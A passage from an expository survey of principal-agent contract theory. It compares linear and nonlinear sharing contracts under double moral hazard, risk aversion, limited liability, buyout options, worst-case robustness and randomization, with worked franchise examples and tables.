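The parties can reach this with a contract that works like a loan. The principal takes output up to 1, and the agent takes the rest and pays her a fixed 0.125. His effort matters only when output is above 1, where he keeps every dollar, so he chooses an effort of 1.5. Her part of the output is worth 0.75 on average, so she supplies the input as long as it costs less than that.

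No linear contract can get the agent to choose an effort of 1.5 and the principal to supply the input. The agent would choose 1.5 only with a share of one, which would leave the principal no reason to do so. The best linear contract gives the agent the largest share at which the principal still supplies the input. If the input costs 0.1, that share is 0.90 and the loss is only 0.2 percent of the surplus. If it costs 0.6, the share drops to about 0.26 and a quarter of the surplus is lost.

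The contract can get first-best effort from both parties even though, as in the team argument, an extra dollar of output can be paid out only once. She needs the full extra dollar when output is below 1 and he needs it when output is above 1, so the contract can give it to her in the first range and to him in the second.

Carroll and Bolte add that a similar example is easy to build with simultaneous efforts. For instance, suppose the principal's effort b costs b²/2 and sets the average of the low outcomes, between 0 and 1, just as the agent's effort sets the average of the high ones. The loan-like contract then gets first-best effort from both. The best linear contract is an equal split, which gets half the first-best effort from each and loses a quarter of the surplus their efforts could add.

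The loan-like contract depends on knowing exactly which outcomes each party's effort affects. If the agent could also improve some of the bad outcomes, he would have no incentive to, since the principal gets all output below 1. In most partnerships the two efforts probably affect some of the same outcomes, so a contract could only partly separate their effects.

### When the agent dislikes risk

Kim and Wang study the case where both parties' efforts are hidden and the agent is risk-averse. The optimal contract is then unique and nonlinear, whereas many contracts are optimal when the agent is risk-neutral. It also makes the agent's pay less sensitive to output than it would be if only the agent worked, because the principal needs an incentive to work too. More surprisingly, the optimal contract does not approach the linear one as the agent's risk aversion falls to zero.

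When the agent is risk-neutral, every contract with the right average pay and the right slope W′(h) does equally well. When the agent is slightly risk-averse, the best of these contracts is the one whose risk costs least. Let r measure the agent's dislike of risk, and let ℓ(y) measure how strongly an output of y indicates high effort. Formally, ℓ(y) is the proportional change in the likelihood of y when the composite effort h rises by one unit, which is negative for low outputs and positive for high ones. For small r, risk has two costs.

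1. The agent wants compensation for uncertain pay. This costs the principal about r/2 times the variance of w(y), his pay.
2. An extra dollar means less to him when he is already well paid, so rewards for good results motivate him less than their money value suggests. The lost incentive is about r/2 times the average of w(y)²·ℓ(y). Each unit of it lowers the surplus by κ, which is the amount the surplus would gain if the parties had one more unit of M′(h) to divide between them.

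The contract that minimizes the two costs together, for a given average pay and a given W′(h), is

w(y) = [A + B·ℓ(y)] / [1 + κ·ℓ(y)],

where the constants A and B deliver that average and that slope. Since r multiplies both costs, it drops out, and the formula describes where the optimal contract goes as r approaches zero. Except by coincidence, this is not a straight line in y.

In Cong and Zhou's example where output lies between 0 and 1 and the agent is 2.5 times as productive as the principal, κ is about 0.14. The formula then gives these payments.

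| Output | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's pay, limit of the optimal contract | −0.46 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Agent's pay, linear contract | −0.18 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The limiting contract punishes failure severely and hardly rewards success because, in this example, an output near 0 is much stronger evidence of low effort than an output near 1 is of high effort.

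The formula fails if 1 + κ·ℓ(y) can reach zero, because the pay it prescribes then grows without limit. With normally distributed luck, this happens when output is low enough. Cong and Zhou report that Kim and Wang had to bound the agent's pay from below and above, which produced a truncated, nonlinear contract.

Kim and Wang's result describes the shape of the optimal contract but not how much the principal gains by using it. The linear contract is exactly optimal when r is zero, so its disadvantage must vanish as r approaches zero. In the example above, with r = 0.1, using the linear contract instead of the curved one costs the principal about 0.0003 out of a profit of 0.255, or roughly 0.1 percent. If a franchisee is nearly risk-neutral, the parties have almost no reason to replace a royalty with a curved contract.

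### How linearity can return

The best-known argument for linear pay with a risk-averse agent is in Holmström and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). Only the agent works in their model. He chooses his effort repeatedly and sees the results so far as he does, while the principal sees only a total, such as the year's profit.

Complicated contracts work less well when the agent can adjust his effort as results come in. If he earns a bonus for reaching a target by December, he can relax once he reaches it in October, or give up if he is hopelessly behind. A linear contract pays him the same for the next sale whatever has happened so far. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmström and Milgrom attribute the optimality of their linear scheme partly to the agent's range of strategies, which lets him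 exploit any nonlinear function of the total. Their linear scheme is the only optimal one, whereas the linear scheme in the composite-effort model is one of many.

The result depends on special assumptions. Edmans and Gabaix, in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, list exponential utility, a money cost of effort, normally distributed noise and continuous time. Exponential utility means that the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much he has already earned. The incentive problem is therefore the same every day and has the same best slope, and equal daily slopes add up to a payment linear in total output.

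The argument depends on its dynamic part. Wang (2013), in *A Note on Moral Hazard and Linear Compensation Schemes*, recalls a result by James Mirrlees for an agent with the same utility and the same noise who chooses his effort only once. The linear contract is then far from optimal, and a contract that imposes a huge fine for a disastrous result can come as close to the first-best as the parties like. Suppose that slacking lowers expected output by one standard deviation. A result ten standard deviations below the norm is then over 13,000 times as likely if the agent slacked as if he worked. A large enough fine for such a result deters slacking, while an agent who works almost never pays it. Wang complains that economists nevertheless cite the dynamic result to justify linear contracts in one-shot models.

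In Wang's one-shot model, both parties are risk-averse and the noise has fatter tails than the normal distribution. The only information output gives about effort is whether output is above or below its expected level. The best contract is linear except for a jump at that level. The slope shares the risk, and is one half if both parties are equally risk-averse, and the jump motivates the agent.

None of this covers the case where both parties exert effort. The formula given earlier for a risk-averse agent's share, k_a²/(k_a² + k_p² + r·σ²), assumes a linear contract. Holmström and Milgrom's theorem supports that assumption when k_p is zero, but when the principal also works, Kim and Wang's result gives reason to doubt it, at least if each party chooses effort only once.

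### When the agent cannot pay

Under a linear contract the agent owes the principal money whenever s·y is less than T. A tenant with no savings cannot pay after a failed harvest. Cong and Zhou study two risk-neutral parties who both work, and they require that the agent's pay never be negative. Their contract, which they call "share-or-nothing with bonus", pays

- nothing if output is below a threshold q;
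- B + s·(y − q) if output is q or more.

The agent gets a bonus B for reaching the threshold and a share s of any output beyond it.

This contract achieves the second-best if and only if

ℓ(y_max) ≥ m_a / [c(e_a) + U],

where y_max is the highest possible output, c(e_a) is the agent's cost of effort and U is the value of his outside option. As before, m_a is his cost of raising the composite effort by one unit. Everything is measured at the second-best efforts. In words, the best possible result must be strong enough evidence of effort, compared with the ratio between the marginal incentive the agent needs and the average pay he is due. The contract must leave him exactly U after his effort, so his average pay is c(e_a) + U.

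The condition applies to every contract in which the agent's pay w(y) is never negative, not only to Cong and Zhou's. The agent's incentive W′(h) is the average of w(y)·ℓ(y). Dividing it by his average pay gives an average of ℓ(y) weighted by his pay at each output, which cannot exceed the largest value, ℓ(y_max). The second-best requires this ratio to equal m_a/[c(e_a) + U], so the condition must hold.

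The condition is also sufficient, because the parties can adjust the threshold. For any bonus, they can set the share so that the agent has the right incentive. With a low threshold, this pays him too much on average. Raising the threshold concentrates his pay on outputs that are better evidence of effort, so the same incentive costs less. If the condition holds, some threshold brings his average pay down to what he is due.

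In Cong and Zhou's first example, the condition holds by a wide margin. Output lies between 0 and 1, both parties are equally productive, effort costs e²/2 and the agent's outside option is worth 0.1. At the second-best, each party supplies effort of about 0.065. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.065/0.102, or about 0.64, while ℓ(1) is about 6.8, so the second-best is achievable. All the contracts below induce the same efforts and give the agent the same average payoff.

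| Contract | Threshold q | Bonus B | Share s | Agent's pay at output 0 | Agent's pay at output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, T = 0.074 | – | – | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| Share above a threshold | 0.21 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Bonus and share | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Bonus only | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Only the linear contract ever requires the agent to pay money. The three threshold contracts also never pay him more than the total output, so they would also work if the principal had no savings.

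Now suppose that the agent's outside option is worth nothing. His average pay should then only cover his effort cost of about 0.002, and the right-hand side rises to about 31, so no contract without negative pay can achieve the second-best. The principal can still induce the same efforts if she leaves the agent a rent (a payoff above his outside option) of at least 0.0075. Otherwise she must settle for different efforts. A poor tenant's landlord would presumably mind paying this extra amount, but Cong and Zhou suggest that a government contracting with a private firm may not, because it cares about the efforts and not about who gets the money.

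Cong and Zhou prefer contracts with a bonus to those that pay only a share above a threshold. Whenever the condition holds, some pure bonus contract achieves the second-best, but a contract that pays only a share above a threshold may need a share greater than one to do so. In their second example, which underlies the table of limiting payments, the agent would need 120 percent of every dollar above 0.35. The principal would lose 20 cents on each extra dollar and so have a reason to sabotage the project or under-report its earnings. Adding a bonus of at least 0.21 lowers the required share to one or less.

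Thresholds also give the agent a reason to gamble. Suppose that, under the second contract in the table, his outlet is heading for an output of 0.2, which would earn him nothing. If he can stake that output on a fair bet that leaves 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise, his expected pay rises to about 0.05. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, assume that an agent can add such noise to his output for free. The principal then wants a contract that never rewards gambling, so the agent's pay can't be convex in output. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the best such contract is linear. Only one party works in their model, but the temptation to gamble doesn't depend on whether the principal works.

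### When the principal can see the agent's effort

So far the contract has depended only on output, but the principal may also see the agent's effort, even if she cannot prove it in court. In *Resolving Double Moral Hazard Problems with Buyout Agreements*, Demski and Sappington (1991) show how the contract can use what she sees. The principal owns the enterprise but can make the agent buy it at a price agreed in advance. Demski and Sappington prove that this option can remove the whole loss from double moral hazard, even if the agent is risk-averse, a court cannot verify the profits and no outsider is available to take money from the parties.

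The franchise example with two equal partners shows how such an option can work when the agent moves first. An effort of e costs e²/200, and each partner should supply 100. Suppose again that the agent could earn 20 elsewhere. The principal pays him a flat wage of 70 and keeps the outlet's income, but after seeing how hard he worked, she can make him buy the outlet for 150. She advertises only after deciding whether to make him buy it.

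1. If he has supplied 100, keeping the outlet is worth 150 to her, because it will bring in 200 and her advertising will cost 50. She gains nothing from a forced sale, so she keeps it.
2. As the owner she receives every extra dollar that her advertising brings in, so she supplies 100.
3. If he has supplied only 90, keeping the outlet is worth 140 to her and selling it brings 150, so she sells. He pays 150 for an outlet that will earn 90 without her advertising. He saved 9.5 on effort and loses 60 on the purchase.

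He therefore supplies 100 and gets 20, his outside option. She gets 80, so the surplus is 100, the first-best level, compared with 75 under the best linear contract. The agent's wage is fixed, so he bears no risk as long as he works. The result is consistent with Holmström's team theorem, which assumes that only output is observable.

The option works only if the principal sees the agent's effort before deciding whether to exercise it. The agent must also be able to pay the price, because otherwise the threat is not credible. This requirement rules out most poor tenants and many small franchisees. The business, including its brand, must also be transferable.

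The parties must also be unwilling or unable to renegotiate the contract. In step 3 both would gain by cancelling the sale, since the outlet is worth 140 with the principal's advertising and 90 without it. Renegotiation does no harm in this example, because she would want at least 10 to cancel and the agent saved only 9.5 by slacking. An agent who has done his job is in greater danger. A forced sale would cost him 50, and at a price of 150 it would cost her nothing, so she could threaten it and demand money not to go through with it. At a slightly lower price she would lose money by carrying out the threat, but a cautious agent might still refuse to sign.

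### How much a linear contract loses

The best evidence on how much a linear contract loses comes from calculations with one-sided moral hazard, in which only the agent works. In *On the Performance of Linear Contracts*, Bose, Pal and Sappington (2007) studied a risk-neutral principal and a risk-averse agent who has no savings, so his pay can never be negative. His effort e produces an average output of p·e, and luck follows a gamma distribution, which can range from sharply skewed to nearly bell-shaped. For many combinations of productivity, risk aversion, effort cost and outside option, they computed the principal's profit under the best contract of any shape and under the best linear contract.

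When p is at least 1, the linear contract gives the principal more than 90 percent of the best possible profit. This share rises to 94 percent when p is at least 4 and to 97 percent when p is at least 10. When p is 0.1, so that effort is very unproductive, it can fall to 82 percent. These bounds exclude cases where the principal earns less than a tenth of the agent's reservation utility even under the best contract, because a tiny absolute loss can then be a large percentage of profit.

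In these calculations, "linear" also includes contracts that pay nothing below a threshold output and a constant share of any output above it. In the benchmark case, with p = 4, the best linear contract pays nothing on output below 4.09 and 87.9 percent of any output above that. The principal earns 3.73 under this contract, against 3.77 under the best contract of any shape. The two contracts pay very different amounts when output is high, but output exceeds 12 less than 1.5 percent of the time, so the difference hardly matters.

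Removing the threshold reduces the principal's profit much more. If the agent receives a share of all output, the best share in the benchmark case is 25 percent. His effort drops by half and the principal's profit falls to 1.85, or 49 percent of the best possible. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2009) calculated this loss over a wide range of cases in *On the Design and Performance of Piece-Rate Contracts*. The table combines the two sets of results for the same agent, whose outside option is worth nothing.

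| Productivity of effort (p) | Best share above a threshold, % of best profit | Best simple piece rate, % of best profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 87.3 |
| 1 | 98.4 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 98.9 | 49.2 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 44.0 |
| 50 | 99.9 | 40.7 |

The two kinds of contract move in opposite directions as effort becomes more productive. The principal then wants a great deal of effort, and a threshold becomes a better way to get it. With a high p, very low outputs are rare if the agent works, so withholding pay for them hurts only an agent who slacks. Under a piece rate she can increase his incentive only by paying him more for every unit, including those he would have produced anyway. (In the gamma distribution p also governs how noisy output is relative to its average, so the table doesn't isolate productivity alone.)

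The threshold acts as a fixed transfer. A share of 87.9 percent above 4.09 equals 0.879·y − 3.60 whenever that is positive, so it is a linear contract with s = 0.879 and T = 3.60, except that the agent never has to pay. A piece rate is a linear contract with T fixed at zero. The large losses in the last column therefore come mainly from the missing transfer rather than from linearity.

The effect of the agent's outside option supports this reading. With p = 2, the piece rate earns 56 percent of the best profit when his reservation utility is zero and 98 percent when it is 1.4. The principal must pay an agent with good alternatives well in any case, so she has less to recover through a transfer. Close to the point where she can no longer afford him, at 1.74, the piece rate earns her less than 1 percent of the best profit, though the best profit is itself very small.

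Linear contracts can also cause large losses in real firms. Bose and colleagues (2009) cite Ferrall and Shearer (1999), who estimated from payroll records that a coal mining firm with a linear bonus scheme earned about half the profit it would have earned under the best scheme.

All these figures concern one-sided moral hazard. Bose and colleagues (2007) leave double moral hazard for future work, and their numbers do not carry over to it. When p = 1, for example, their best linear contract gives the agent 112 percent of output above the threshold. The principal therefore loses 12 cents on every extra dollar, which does no harm if her effort doesn't affect output. But a franchisor with this contract would stop advertising as soon as sales looked likely to pass the threshold.

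## Proofs based on the worst case

The nonlinear contracts that beat a linear one depend on detailed knowledge. The loan-like contract works only if the parties know which outcomes each effort affects, and a bonus works only if they know how much luck affects output. A franchisor signing a new franchisee usually knows much less.

Carroll and Bolte begin with an example in which the agent keeps a quarter of the output and the principal keeps the rest. She doesn't know all the ways he could run the outlet, but she knows one that would leave him an expected 1,000 after the cost of his effort. He would only choose another if it also left him at least 1,000. The cost of effort can't be negative, so his quarter must average at least 1,000 and her three-quarters at least 3,000. The 3,000 is her guarantee, the lowest expected payoff the contract gives her across all the environments she considers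 possible.

The argument comes from *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015), where only the agent works. Each action has a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over output. The principal knows some of his actions, but he may have others, and she judges a contract by its worst case. Carroll proved that if the agent's pay can never be negative, no contract guarantees her more than the best linear contract with T = 0.

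Suppose the agent can produce an expected output of 24 at a cost of 8. With a share s, he can secure an expected payoff of 24s − 8, so expected output is at least 24 − 8/s, and the principal gets a fraction 1 − s of it. A higher share raises the lowest possible output but leaves her a smaller fraction of it. The best share is √(8/24), or about 0.58, which guarantees her an expected payoff of about 4.29.

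This result requires limited liability. If the agent could pay any sum, the principal would sell him the project for 16, the whole known surplus, and no contract could guarantee her more. Carroll's theorem therefore doesn't explain why a franchisor takes a royalty from a franchisee who could afford to buy her out.

### When the principal supplies an input

Carroll and Bolte drop limited liability and let the principal make a hidden choice too. As in their loan-like example, she first supplies or withholds an input, such as a local advertising campaign, and the agent then acts. Without the input, output is zero. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the agent owes the fixed transfer T whether or not she supplies the input. An analyst, who may be the principal herself, knows the input's cost and some of the agent's possible actions.

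They call a contract eligible if it meets three conditions whatever unknown actions the agent has:

- the principal's guarantee is positive;
- it is at least what she would get by withholding the input, which is T under a linear contract;
- the agent's guarantee is at least zero.

The second condition makes her willing to supply the input even if she expects the worst from the agent, so she will supply it whatever she believes about him.

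Suppose the input costs 4 and the agent can then produce 24 at a cost of 8, so the known surplus is 12. For any share s, the principal can set T = 24s − 8, which leaves the agent with zero if he uses the known action. Her worst case is a costless action that also leaves him with zero. Its output y satisfies s·y = T, so y = 24 − 8/s.

| Share s | Transfer T | Lowest expected output | Principal's part of that output | Does it cover the input? | Principal's guarantee |
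|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.00 | Exactly | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 4.27 | Yes | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 4.00 | Exactly | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 3.77 | No | – |
| 0.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 2.80 | No | – |

Raising the agent's share raises the lowest possible output, and the principal collects the gain through the transfer T. But at a share of 0.7, her part of that output no longer covers the cost of her input. She could do better by keeping the transfer and withholding the input, and an agent who foresees this won't sign. The best contract therefore gives the agent the largest share at which the principal is still sure to supply the input. In this example, that share is s = 2/3, with T = 8 and a guarantee of 8.

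If Y is the known output, c the agent's cost and c_p the cost of the input, this share is the larger solution of

(1 − s)·(Y − c/s) = c_p.

No solution exists if the input costs too much. In the example, the principal's part of the lowest output never exceeds 4.29, which is also her guarantee in Carroll's one-sided model. Carroll and Bolte prove that an eligible contract exists only if some known action yields a positive surplus of at least 2·√(c·c_p). The example barely meets this condition, with a surplus of 12 against a requirement of 11.3. If the input cost 4.5, the surplus would fall to 11.5 and the requirement would rise to 12, so no eligible contract would exist. The amount the principal can guarantee herself drops abruptly from almost 5.9 to nothing when the input's cost passes 4.29.

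In this model, the agent's share falls as his effort becomes more costly. His share is 0.67 when the known action costs 8, and would be 0.72 if it cost 7. Carroll and Bolte contrast this with the usual prediction that his share rises with the size of his own moral hazard problem. Here, a higher cost makes low-cost, unproductive actions more tempting to him. This reduces what the principal can count on from supplying the input, so she needs a larger share.

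The contrast depends on using cost to measure the agent's moral hazard problem. In the linear-quadratic model, costlier effort would also lower his share, because he would respond less to incentives, while more productive effort would raise it. Higher productivity raises his share here too, and it would be 0.8 if the known output were 30 instead of 24.

### Replacing any contract with a line

The table compares only linear contracts. Carroll and Bolte's main theorem is that if any eligible contract exists, some linear contract gives the principal the highest guarantee among all eligible contracts, including nonlinear ones. The proof takes an arbitrary contract w(y) and finds a linear contract that does at least as well.

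1. Plot the agent's pay against output. Every action, known or unknown, has an expected output and an expected pay. These are averages of points on the curve, so they lie in the region that the curve and the straight lines between its points fill.
2. The agent's known actions assure him some payoff u. He will never choose an action whose expected pay is below u.
3. Among the points that remain, the worst for the principal lies on the edge of the region, where output is as low as it can be while the agent still expects u.
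4. Draw the line that touches the region at that point. The curve never rises above it, so the line pays the agent at least as much as w(y) at every output.
5. Use the line as the contract. The agent is still sure of at least u. Along the line the principal's pay never falls as the agent's rises, so whenever he expects u or more, she gets at least what she got at the old worst point.
6. The line also pays the agent at least as much when output is zero, so withholding the input is no more attractive to the principal than before. Supplying it guarantees her at least as much as before, so she still supplies it.

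Steps 1 to 5 follow Carroll's one-sided proof closely, and step 6 deals with the principal's own incentive.

For example, suppose the agent pays 4 up front and receives a bonus of 12 if output reaches 24. The known action leaves him with zero. The principal's worst case is a costless gamble that produces 24 a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble also leaves the agent with zero. Expected output is 8, and the principal's guarantee is 4. The touching line runs from a payment of −4 at zero output to 8 at an output of 24, so it is the contract with s = 0.5 and T = 4 in the first row of the table. This linear contract has the same guarantee as the bonus contract, and raising the share to 2/3 doubles that guarantee.

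The linear contract ties with the bonus contract because the known action always produces exactly 24, and both contracts pay the same at that output. Carroll and Bolte show that only linear contracts are optimal when every known productive action could result in any level of output. In the composite-effort model, by contrast, a linear contract is only one of many optimal contracts.

### A cheaper input

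A real franchisor has more choices than supplying one input or nothing. Carroll and Bolte's Example 2 keeps the original, better input and adds a cheap one, which costs the principal 2 and lets the agent produce 12 at a cost of 3. Suppose at first that the principal picks whichever input gives her the higher guarantee.

The contract with s = 2/3 and T = 8 now fails. If she supplies the cheap input, the agent's known action leaves him with 8 − 3 − 8 = −3. He will take only actions that leave him at least that much, so output is at least 7.5, and her guarantee is 2.5 + 8 − 2 = 8.5. The better input guarantees her only 8, so she would choose the cheap one, and the agent would refuse to sign. No other share makes her choose the better input either. The best linear contract uses the cheap input, with s = 0.75 and T = 6, and guarantees her 6.

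A nonlinear contract can still guarantee 8. The agent pays the principal 8 if output is 12 or less. Between 12 and 24 his net pay rises from −8 to 8, and above 24 he receives two-thirds of output minus 8, as before. With the cheap input he has no reason to work, so her guarantee is at most 8 − 2 = 6. The better input still guarantees her 8, so she supplies it. The flat part of the schedule makes the cheap input unattractive to her, which a linear contract cannot do without also changing her incentives everywhere else.

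This contract works only if the analyst can predict exactly how the principal will choose. Carroll and Bolte relax that assumption in three ways. Under each, the contract fails in a case where the cheap input, or a similar one, also lets the agent produce 24 at a cost of 9.

- The principal may know of actions that the analyst doesn't. If she knows of this one, the cheap input guarantees her 9.5, so she chooses it.
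- She may have inputs that the analyst didn't foresee. If a costless input makes this action possible, it guarantees her 11.5.
- She may know all the agent's actions and simply choose the input that pays her most. The cheap input then gives her 14 and the better one 12.

In all three cases the agent gets −1, so the analyst can no longer promise him that signing is safe. Carroll and Bolte prove that when the contract must protect the agent against any one of these possibilities, a linear contract again gives the principal the best guarantee. The third result covers only contracts under which the agent's pay never falls as output rises.

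The extra uncertainty reduces what the principal can guarantee herself. In the example, the best linear contract under the first or third assumption has s = 0.75 and T = 6, and it guarantees her 6. Under the second, the share is about 0.55 and the guarantee is only 2.1, because she might have an input that costs her nothing and benefits the agent little.

The model with several inputs can also restore the usual prediction about the agent's share. Whenever her willingness to supply the input isn't the binding limit, the best share under the first two assumptions is

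s = √c / (√c + √(c_p − c_min)),

where c_min is the cost of the cheapest input, or zero under the second assumption. A higher share makes the agent less likely to switch to cheap, unproductive actions but makes the principal more likely to switch to a cheaper input. A higher c makes the first danger more serious, so the share rises with the agent's cost.

### Teams and noisy experiments

In Carroll and Bolte's model, the agent acts after the principal. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) study team members who act simultaneously and may have unknown actions. They find that a contract with any guarantee must align the members' interests, and that it must be linear if the payments have to add up to output. For a principal and an agent who both work, this is a much stronger result, because every nonlinear way of sharing output guarantees nothing.

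Suppose a contract splits an output of 100 equally but gives the agent 10 and the principal 40 if output is 50. At first, they produce 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, so each party expects 25.

1. The principal finds a costless action that changes the odds to a 65 percent chance of 50. She expects 26 and the agent 6.5.
2. He responds with one that gives a 14 percent chance of 100. Each now expects 7.
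3. She responds with an 18 percent chance of 50, which is worth 7.2 to her and 1.8 to him.

Expected output has fallen from 50 to 9, and similar responses can drive it towards zero. Under an equal split at every output, neither party could gain by lowering expected output, so the process would never start. Carroll and Bolte point out that their order of moves rules out long chains of responses like this, which is why nonlinear contracts can still offer some guarantee in their model. A positive guarantee is possible in Dai and Toikka's model under essentially the same condition as in Carroll and Bolte's, the one with 2·√(c·c_p).

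A linear contract can also guarantee a fixed fraction of the surplus. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm whose engineer privately knows how good a new product feature might be and decides whether to test it. The firm launches the feature if a noisy experiment looks favourable. Because features differ greatly in value, the paper judges a contract by the fraction of the firm's full-information profit that it guarantees, rather than by its lowest profit.

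Suppose an experiment costs the engineer 1 and the firm 3. If the engineer receives a quarter of the feature's long-run value, he bears a quarter of the total cost and gets a quarter of the total benefit. He therefore runs exactly the experiments that are worth running, and the firm keeps three-quarters of the surplus from each. This works only if he also bears a quarter of the losses from a harmful feature. If the firm can charge him only up to a fixed sum, he may gain from testing bad features that could pass by luck. Depending on how low that limit is and how good features usually are, the firm may then need to add a bonus for each launch, or may be unable to guarantee itself any positive fraction of the surplus. Only the engineer's choice is hidden in this model, so it doesn't cover how to motivate the firm.

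### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The worst cases in these proofs are extreme. In the table, the principal guards against an agent who can produce 12 without any effort, although the only action she knows of costs him 8. Carroll raises this objection about the one-sided model and shows that a linear contract is still optimal in a more realistic version, where the principal knows that any given level of expected output costs the agent at least a certain amount, and that this minimum rises at an increasing rate.

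However, the shape of the best contract does depend on what she knows about costs. If she also knows that erratic output can cost less to produce than steady output with the same average, the best contract can be quadratic. The linear shape therefore reflects her uncertainty about everything except average output.

Carroll's results are the same if the principal considers only the possibility that the agent has one unknown action. But that action could be anything, and the proof would fail if she could limit it to actions close to the ones she knows. If the agent might get large private benefits from bad actions, for example by stealing the output, no contract guarantees her anything.

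Data from past contracts can also change which contract is best in the worst case. *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022) studies a principal who has data on the results of earlier contracts but knows nothing about the agent's other actions or their costs. The contract with the best guarantee mixes the earlier contracts with one that gives the agent all of any additional output. If she has data on only one earlier contract, she does best to keep it. A firm that has always paid bonuses would then have a worst-case reason to continue paying them.

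Carroll's worst-case model can be interpreted loosely, as describing people who can't specify their situation precisely and so choose a contract that does reasonably well across many rough descriptions of it. Linear contracts suit that purpose because their guarantee requires little knowledge. Carroll doesn't claim that people who write contracts literally solve worst-case problems.

The worst case also affects which linear contract is best, so Carroll warns against using the theorem to justify assuming that everyone knows the environment while allowing only linear contracts, a common shortcut in applied work. In the one-sided example, if the principal knew that the agent's only alternative to the known action was to do nothing, she would give him a third of the output, just enough to cover his cost of 8, and keep 16. If he may also have unknown actions, that share guarantees her nothing,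 and the share with the best guarantee is 0.58.

When both parties' efforts are hidden, planning for the worst case lowers the agent's share instead. If the principal were sure that the agent would use the known action, she would supply the input at any agent's share up to 5/6, since her sixth of 24 would cover its cost. Allowing for the worst case lowers his share to 2/3. She loses nothing if he uses the known action, because the transfer of 8 and her third of the output give her the whole surplus of 12 after the cost of the input. But if the agent could choose among many known levels of effort, the lower share would also lead him to work less.

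### Drawing the contract by lot

The proofs so far compare contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that in Carroll's one-sided model the principal can do better by choosing at random between two linear contracts, if the best single share is above zero.

In the one-sided example again, the best share is 0.58. The worst case is then a costless action that produces 10.1, which guarantees the principal 4.29. Her guarantee rises to 4.68 if she instead tosses a coin between shares of 0.58 and 0.5, and the agent sees the result before he acts. If she always offered 0.5, the worst case would be a costless action that produces only 8. But an agent who could also produce 10.1 at no cost would do so under either share. Offering 0.5 half the time therefore doesn't reduce output in the worst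 case, and it lowers what she pays him.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best lottery. If U(s) is the payoff that the agent's known actions assure him at share s, her guarantee is the largest value of

U(s) / (−ln(1 − s)).

In the example, U(s) is 24s − 8, and the principal draws the agent's share at random from the range zero to about 0.70. Her guarantee is about 7.31, which is 70 percent more than under the best single contract. This percentage gain grows without limit as the cost of the known action approaches its output. Randomizing doesn't have to hurt the agent. In another example, the best single contract pays the agent essentially nothing and guarantees the principal 1.25, while the best lottery almost always gives him a positive share and guarantees her 1.53.

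These results weaken the case for any particular share but not for linearity. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that any lottery over a finite number of contracts can be replaced by a lottery over linear contracts that does at least as well. They also show that the principal doesn't have to commit to the lottery, because in the worst case every share in the range gives her the same payoff.

A lottery over contracts helps the principal if the agent's set of actions is already fixed when she draws the contract, but not if the worst case can depend on the result of the draw. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the first assumption is reasonable when the uncertainty concerns physical facts, such as which agent she has hired or what his equipment can do, since a draw can't change those. Even so, franchise chains that charge every outlet the same royalty are not using such a lottery.

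These results also require limited liability. Without it, Kambhampati notes, the principal can guarantee herself the whole known surplus by selling the project, so a lottery cannot raise her guarantee. The results don't carry over directly to a principal who must also work. In Carroll and Bolte's model, she cannot profitably sell the project because she would then withhold her input, and any lottery draw that left her unwilling to supply it would also produce nothing.

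## Private information when only one side's effort is hidden

In Carroll's worst-case model, the principal knows some of what the agent can do and judges each contract by the worst case over the rest. Economists more often assume that she doesn't know one fact about him, such as his ability, but knows how likely each value is. The agent knows this fact, called his type, before he signs. Only the agent works in this section, so if the principal knew his type and he could pay, she would sell him the project.

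Without knowing his type, she can't tell what price to ask. Suppose that output is

y = θ + e + noise,

where θ is the agent's ability and e is his effort, which costs him e²/2. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1, and his outside option is worth zero. An agent who owns the whole output supplies an effort of 1, so the project is worth θ + 0.5 to him. If the principal could see θ, she would charge exactly that and earn 1 on average. As she can't, her best single price is 0.75. The least able quarter of agents refuse it, and she earns only about 0.56.

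### Choosing from a menu

The principal does better if she lets the agent choose from a menu of linear contracts. For any s between 0 and 1, he can keep a share s of output by paying her T = s².

1. With a share s, another unit of effort brings him s and costs him e, so he supplies e = s.
2. He expects s·(θ + s) from his share, spends s²/2 on effort and pays s². This leaves him with s·θ − s²/2.
3. That is largest at s = θ, where it equals θ²/2.

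An agent of ability 0.5 therefore keeps half the output and pays 0.25. Nobody refuses, because even the least able agent gets zero.

| Ability θ | Share s | Transfer T | Expected output | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff | First-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1 |
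| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The principal now earns 0.67 on average. The agent's payoff of θ²/2 is his information rent, the amount above his outside option that she must leave him because she doesn't know his type. The most able agent keeps the whole output and works at the first-best level. The least able agent gets a share of zero and exerts no effort, although his effort would be as productive as any other agent's.

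### Virtual surplus

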